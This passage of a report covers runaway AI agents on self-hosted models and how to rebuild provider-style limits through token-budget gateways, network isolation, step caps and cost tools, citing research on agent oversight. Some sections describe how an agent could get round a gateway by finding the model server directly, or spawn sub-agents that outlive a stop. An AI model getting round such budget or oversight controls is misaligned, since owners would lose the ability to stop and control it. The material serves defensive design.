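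- ClawKit's *Fix Ollama 5-Minute Timeout* describes an OpenClaw user with a 20-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4080 graphics card. OpenClaw cut off every long answer at exactly five minutes and then retried in an infinite loop. At that rate, it could throw away 96 partial answers in eight hours.
- In *Gemma4*, a thread on Google's developer forum, a user running Gemma 4 on an Apple computer found that it "almost always" fell into repetitive reasoning with any of four coding agents.
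- In *The assistant remains in a loop*, a thread about a home voice assistant, one participant warns that a model that has overrun its context window may keep talking until the owner kills the Ollama process.

Such reports suggest that small local models may loop more often than the large models providers sell. In *OpenClaw with Local Models*, sqblg claims that most small and medium-sized local models eventually fail to follow OpenClaw's long instructions and strict tool format. The post is weak evidence because it promotes a program that sends harder tasks to paid models. If local agents ran away twice as often as agents using providers' models, and each runaway lasted seven times as long, they would spend 14 times as many hours looping.

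Local loops are probably more common than public reports suggest. Someone who gets a $6,000 bill has a reason to investigate and write about it, but few people would write about 34 cents of electricity.

No study appears to compare runaway agents on hosted and local models. The closest measurement comes from *AgentStop*, in which Pham, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) ran a local coding agent on 500 real software faults. They used a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on an Apple laptop and allowed each run up to 100 steps.

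The agent failed on 406 tasks, or 81 per cent of them. Failed runs took about nine minutes and used 3 watt-hours on average, roughly twice the time and energy of successful ones. No run that went past step 60 produced a correct answer, but many of them continued to the 100-step maximum. Without that limit, the owner would presumably have waited longer and still not received a correct answer.

Failing a task is different from running away, and Pham and colleagues did not test a hosted agent for comparison. But their figures do support the argument about cost. At 20 cents a kilowatt-hour, all 406 failed runs together cost about 24 cents in electricity. Pham and colleagues cite a cost of about $1 for a task like this on a paid service, so the same number of failures there would cost about $400.

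### What research on oversight and open models covers

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) comes closest to describing the oversight that is lost when no provider is involved. A "deployer", the paper's term for a company that runs an agent for its users, can enforce usage caps as the agent works and pause unusual activity until the user approves it, because all the agent's traffic passes through the deployer.

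A deployer can also combine information from many agents, while an individual owner would see only one of them. Chan and colleagues give the example of agents that each move data or money quickly. One such agent may be harmless, but vast numbers acting at once can overload a server or crash a market.

Even a deployer cannot see everything its agents do. Chan and colleagues warn that there is no reliable way to tell when an agent has created a sub-agent, so stopping the original may not stop everything it started. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that agents work too fast and at too large a scale for traditional monitoring.

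Chan and colleagues recognise that people can bypass deployers by running agents on their own hardware or rented machines. They propose two other places to apply oversight. Companies that rent out computing power could ask large customers what they are running, and the services agents use could require agents to identify themselves.

Checks by computing companies would do little about an agent running on a home computer, because its owner is not their customer. Requiring agents to identify themselves to outside services is more promising for dealing with accidents. If a looping agent kept contacting a booking site, an identifier could help the site find the owner or block that agent without blocking other users. But an agent can avoid the requirement by using the website as a person would.

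These measures also have drawbacks. A few companies dominate the market for computing power, and Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring all their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. They call for further study and do not recommend immediate adoption. Such broad surveillance would be hard to justify for a problem that often costs its owner a few cents.

Research on the risks of open models mostly concerns intentional misuse rather than accidents. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) lists local inference and the developer's inability to monitor use or withdraw access among the distinctive properties of open models. But it defines marginal risk as the extra risk from intentional misuse, compared with closed models or older technology. It covers seven kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and scams, but no accidents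 by well-meaning owners.

Their method could still be applied to runaway agents. The steps are to identify the threat, assess the risk and defences that existed without open models, look for evidence of added risk, consider how easily people could defend against it, and state the assumptions. For runaways, the threat is fairly clear and ordinary defences such as mail limits already exist, but there is almost no evidence on the added risk.

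Kapoor and colleagues also warn against assuming that closed models are inherently safer, and recommend checking how well their safeguards work. That advice applies to provider caps, some of which act late or not at all. They add that it is unclear how responsibility for safety is divided between an open model's developer and its user. A person who downloads a model may therefore assume that someone else has made it safe.

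Tse and colleagues' category for accidents contains only two: further training that unintentionally weakens a model's safeguards, and a flaw in a popular model that spreads to the many products built on it. They do not list runaway agents as a separate risk. Their framework also leaves out loss of control, because they found "no substantial evidence" that releasing a model's weights makes that risk worse than proprietary release does.

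One of the framework's two sponsors, Z.AI, develops models, so it has an interest in how people judge open releases. The reason for the omission has some merit, but the lack of evidence is only weakly reassuring. Tse and colleagues themselves say that decentralised release makes the use and effects of open models harder to track. Runaway agents on private machines are especially hard to count. Nobody outside McCanna's home would have known about the 20-hour run if McCanna had not written about it.

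## Can the same limits be rebuilt on a self-hosted system?

An owner can mostly rebuild these limits on a self-hosted system. A provider's control is useful against runaway agents because it counts all of an account's agents together, runs outside the agent's process, works while nobody is watching and is on by default. An owner can reproduce the first three properties on a home machine with existing software. Having the limit on by default is harder to reproduce, because someone has to choose to set it up and saves very little money by doing so.

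### A gateway between the agent and the model

The closest replacement is a gateway, a program that receives the agent's requests, checks them against a budget and passes them on to the model. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, designed one to stop attackers from wasting an agent's tokens, but the same accounting works for accidents:

1. The agent sends its request to the gateway instead of the model.
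2. The gateway counts the tokens in the request and adds the most the model is allowed to write in reply. This total is the quote.
3. If the quote fits in the remaining budget, the gateway reserves that amount and forwards the request. If not, it returns an error and the model never runs.
4. When the reply arrives, the gateway charges the tokens actually used and returns the rest of the reservation to the budget.

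The gateway reserves tokens before the model starts work, so no billing delay can cause an overshoot, provided the quote really is the maximum. Chen and colleagues also give each part of a task its budget only once, so an agent cannot get more tokens by failing and starting again. They set separate limits on the number of calls, their duration and the size of tool results, since a tool can run for hours without using any model tokens.

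Gateway software often sets budgets in money, so the owner of a local model has to give it a made-up price. *Custom LLM Pricing*, in the manual for the widely used gateway LiteLLM, explains how to set a price per token or per second. LiteLLM's *Budget Routing* covers daily budgets for individual models. At a made-up price of $1 per million tokens, a budget of $2 a day limits the model to 2 million tokens a day.

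LiteLLM skips every budget check for a model, including the limit for the whole gateway, if the owner explicitly sets both its input and output prices to zero. Zero is the obvious price for a local model, and LiteLLM's example is a model running in Ollama on the owner's computer. Leaving the price blank may not be safe either, because LiteLLM can charge $0 when it looks up a model in the wrong part of its price list.

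A price per second may suit a local machine better, since a loop there uses up time. At a tenth of a cent per second, a budget of $3.60 buys an hour of model time. LiteLLM charges for the full length of each request, including any wait, so 20 sub-agents waiting on one slow machine would use up the budget in about three minutes.

### A budget of 2 million tokens a day

Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 1,000 at each step, as in the earlier examples. It writes 500 tokens per call, and the owner caps each call's output at 2,000. Over 100 steps the loop would use 6 million tokens, but the daily budget is 2 million.

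| Call | Tokens in the request | Total used afterwards | Left in the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,500 | 1,989,500 |
| 20 | 29,000 | 400,000 | 1,600,000 |
| 40 | 49,000 | 1,200,000 | 800,000 |
| 54 | 63,000 | 1,998,000 | 2,000 |
| 55 | 64,000 | Refused | 2,000 |

The quote for the 55th call is 66,000 tokens, so the gateway refuses it. At ten seconds a call, the loop has run for nine minutes and used a third of the tokens it would otherwise have used.

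Because the agents share one daily budget, every other agent on the machine has now lost its allowance too. A smaller budget for each task, within the daily total, avoids most of this. The daily budget also resets the next day, so a program that keeps retrying would then get another 2 million tokens. For an unattended agent, it is safer if the gateway keeps refusing requests until a person clears the stop.

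If the agent program responds to the refusal by switching to a paid model on its fallback list, a limit meant to stop a free loop could make that loop expensive.

### Closing the way round

A gateway limits only the requests that pass through it. Chen and colleagues keep the model's credentials away from the agent, so the agent cannot call the model directly. A model server on a home computer often requires no credentials. An agent that can run commands might find the server's address while trying to clear an error, and could then bypass the gateway.

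The operating system can block this route. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) describes how Linux can isolate a program's network connections and use firewall rules to restrict where it connects. The owner could isolate the agent this way so that it can reach the gateway but not the model server. The agent must also lack the administrator rights needed to change the firewall rules.

Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, builds budgets into the software that runs the agents. An agent there can create tools and start child agents, but each operation needs both permission and enough budget. Zhang does not claim that the system isolates agents as strongly as an operating system kernel would. The design also assumes a fully trusted administrator, so it can restrain an agent but can't stop an owner from removing the limit.

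### Step caps, time limits and operating-system quotas

Simpler limits also work with nobody watching. The table compares them on the same 100-step loop.

| Limit | Effect on the loop | Counts all agents together? | Outside the agent's process? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway, 2 million tokens a day | Stops it after 54 calls | Yes, if there is no way round it | Yes | No |
| Cap of 50 steps | Stops it after 1.75 million tokens | Usually not | Usually not | In some toolkits |
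| Time limit of one hour | None; the loop ends after about 17 minutes | Only if it covers every agent's process | Yes, if the operating system enforces it | Rarely |
| Quota on processor use and memory | Probably none | Yes, within one group of processes | Yes | Rarely |

The step cap works well here only because each step is small. If the agent opens a 50,000-token file at step 10, the same 50 steps use 3.75 million tokens, while the gateway stops the loop after 32 calls. Twenty sub-agents, each with its own 50-step cap, can together use 35 million tokens.

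A time limit is more useful on a local machine than on a paid API, because the hardware restricts how much an agent can do in an hour. But a time limit stops a long, useful job just as it stops an agent stuck in a loop.

Operating-system quotas measure the memory and other resources that an agent's own processes use. *AgentCgroup* (2026) explains how Linux can put an agent and all the processes it starts into one group, slow the group when it uses too much memory, and freeze or end all of it with one command. This protects the computer from an agent that starts a huge compilation. But a loop of model calls would barely count against the quota, because the agent program mostly waits while a separate server does the work, largely on the graphics card. The freeze command is still valuable, because a gateway could trigger it when the budget runs out and stop the agent's tools along with its model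 calls.

### What Khan's tests found

Khan, who compiled the overruns listed earlier, also built and tested a program that checks each call against a budget before sending it. In the main test, an agent using Claude Sonnet 4 was stuck in a retry loop with a two-cent spending cap. Khan's program kept the agent under the cap in all 30 runs, while each of five existing safeguards let it go over in all 30.

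Those five agents all had some protection. Three had step caps, which limited the number of calls but not their cost. In a related test with a smaller cap, step-capped agents exceeded the cap by as much as 1,395 per cent. The other two, including a LiteLLM gateway, tracked spending but checked it only after each call, so they let one call too many through. An owner who installs a gateway should therefore find out whether it checks spending before or after each call.

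The 30 runs are weaker evidence than they sound, because Khan had turned off the randomness in the model's replies and the runs were nearly identical. Another 160 runs, most with some randomness, also produced no overshoot.

Khan's program is written in Rust, a language whose compiler can reject code that uses the same budget twice. This check made no difference for a single agent, because a four-line counter in Python also stayed under the cap in all 30 runs. It did make a difference when three sub-agents shared a budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each call cost 23 units, but the program reserved 31 to be safe.

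| How the sub-agents shared the budget | Calls allowed | Units spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 units, checked without a lock | 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| 60 units, with a lock so that only one can reserve at a time | 1 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| 60 units, split into three parts of 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| 100 units, split into three parts of 33 | 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |

The first version fails because of the race condition described earlier. The lock and splitting the budget both fix this, but they also refuse calls that the budget would have covered. Sixty units would have been enough for two calls. Khan's default estimate reserves four to six times what a call actually uses, so a budget that relies on it can stop an agent well before it has used its allowance.

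Local inference should make the estimate easier, because the owner has the tokenizer and can count the tokens in each request exactly. With hosted models, exact counting added one to two seconds to each call.

The quote is not a guaranteed maximum for reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, if the provider charges for this hidden text even when it exceeds the request's output limit. Some providers do, and Khan puts the hidden text at 5 to 50 times the length of the visible answer. An owner who runs the model can see and count these tokens, but should check that the server's output limit includes them.

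The budget also depends on accurate usage figures. When Khan simulated a provider that reported half the real usage, 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, and when it reported a fifth, all of them did. On a local system, the equivalent would be a gateway that misreads the server's counts, and the owner can check for this by comparing the gateway's figures with the server's log. Khan did not study people using the program over time, so the tests show that a pre-call budget can keep sessions under the cap but don't show whether owners who install one have fewer accidents.

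### Knowing the worst case before the run

A gateway stops an agent when the budget is gone. Bhardwaj and colleagues also want the owner to know the most a job could use before it starts. Their system divides a job into parts, each with a maximum number of attempts and an independent check that decides whether the work is done. If a later part fails, the system can send the work back to an earlier one for repair. They prove that the total number of attempts cannot exceed:

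(R + 1) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ)

Here R is the number of repair rounds allowed, and each m is the maximum number of attempts for one part. A job whose three parts allow 10, 5 and 5 attempts, with two repair rounds, can make at most 3 × 20 = 60 attempts. The repair limit has to cover the whole job, because if each part had its own limit that reset whenever the part restarted, two parts could keep sending work back to each other forever.

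This limits only the number of attempts, and an attempt can contain many model calls, so the owner also has to cap the tokens in each attempt. With a cap of 100,000, the job above could use at most 6 million tokens. The proof also assumes that every attempt eventually ends, so each model call needs a time limit in case it hangs.

Bhardwaj and colleagues found that their own time limit did not work as declared. The system checked the elapsed time only before each attempt, so the limit could not stop an attempt already running. One loop with a limit of 120 seconds ran for more than 300 seconds, until an unrelated default setting ended it.

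Fixing this exposed a second fault. Of the 69 loops they had released, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts, or six seconds each, but a real agent typically took about 48 seconds per turn. Nobody had noticed because their tests used a dummy agent that finished in 0.4 seconds. If the limit had worked from the start, it would have cut off nearly every real job.

They now ask of every limit, "what test fails if I delete the enforcement?" The owner of a home system can do something similar with a local version of the OpenAI customer's $1 test, by setting the gateway's budget to 1,000 tokens, sending a longer request and checking that the gateway refuses it.

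Another of their limits may be more useful for a loop that costs nothing. It stops the job after a set number of consecutive attempts that change no files. With the limit set to three, a stuck agent stopped after three attempts instead of ten.

### In the request path or beside it

Microsoft's description of TokenOps, an open-source system for controlling the cost of agent runs, distinguishes controls inside the request path from those outside it. A control in the path can refuse a call before it happens. One outside the path reads records of calls, so it can report a problem only after the call has gone through. Microsoft gives LiteLLM as one example of the first kind and Langfuse, a monitoring tool, as its example of the second.

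TokenOps sits in the request path and counts spending across a whole run, including sub-agents and agents in other processes. An early version gave each of two agents its own counter, so a $2 limit for the run allowed $4. Microsoft fixed this with one shared record of spending. By default, TokenOps still reads a local copy of that record to save time and updates the shared one after each call, so an owner who wants a strict limit has to choose the slower setting.

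TokenOps tries to correct a run before stopping it. At about 80 per cent of the budget, it switches to a cheaper model or shortens the prompt. If the agent keeps repeating an action and getting the same result, TokenOps adds a correction to the prompt, then halts the run until a person resumes it. This repetition check could catch a loop on a self-hosted system long before a token budget runs out.

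Microsoft tested its own product against having no controls. In 27 trials, the average cost per run fell from 6.8 cents to 1.4, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26. These figures do not show whether the answers were right. The results suggest that steering an agent can save money, but a plain budget might have achieved part of the saving.

TokenOps is in the request path, but it runs inside the agent's own program, where it wraps the code that calls the model. An agent that can edit that program or call the model some other way could avoid it, so a separate gateway is the safer place for the final limit.

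Monitoring outside the request path is still useful. McCanna's stuck model received no requests, so a gateway would have had nothing to count, but a separate program monitoring the chip could have restarted the server.

### Who sets the limit, and who keeps it

All these tools let the person they restrict set the limit. A provider has its own reasons to keep a cap in place, such as avoiding unpaid bills and overloaded servers. The owner of a local machine can remove the cap to let a nearly finished job complete, and may forget to restore it.

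The owner has little financial reason to keep such a limit. Stopping the example loop after nine minutes, instead of letting it run all day on the RTX 5090 PC, saves about $2.84 in electricity. A mistaken stop that wastes 15 minutes of the owner's time, valued at $30 an hour, costs $7.50. The limit would have to prevent between two and three day-long runaways for every mistaken stop to break even. LiteLLM presents its zero-price setting as a way to keep free local models available to people who have spent their budgets, which is reasonable if a runaway would waste only electricity.

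A limit matters more when a runaway loop blocks a shared machine or affects other people. A company can have one person set the limit and another run the agent. Somebody working alone cannot easily do that, so the best hope for most home users is that agent programs come with a limit already switched on. But the makers of these programs have a reason to set it high, because users will notice when it stops a job early more often than when it prevents a loop.

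Where an owner does set a local limit, it can be much better than a provider's because it can act on the next call and be set for a single task. Suppose a task normally takes 20 steps, which use 400,000 tokens in the example above. A limit of 1 million tokens leaves ample room for a harder run than usual and stops a loop after 35 steps, or about six minutes. At the Opus 5.5 prices given earlier, the full 100-step loop would cost about $2.72, so it could run more than 180 times before reaching Anthropic's $500 monthly cap.

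An owner can choose such a number from a few normal runs. An owner who will maintain only one limit should put it on the agent that can send messages or spend money, since stopping that agent can prevent much larger losses than wasted electricity.
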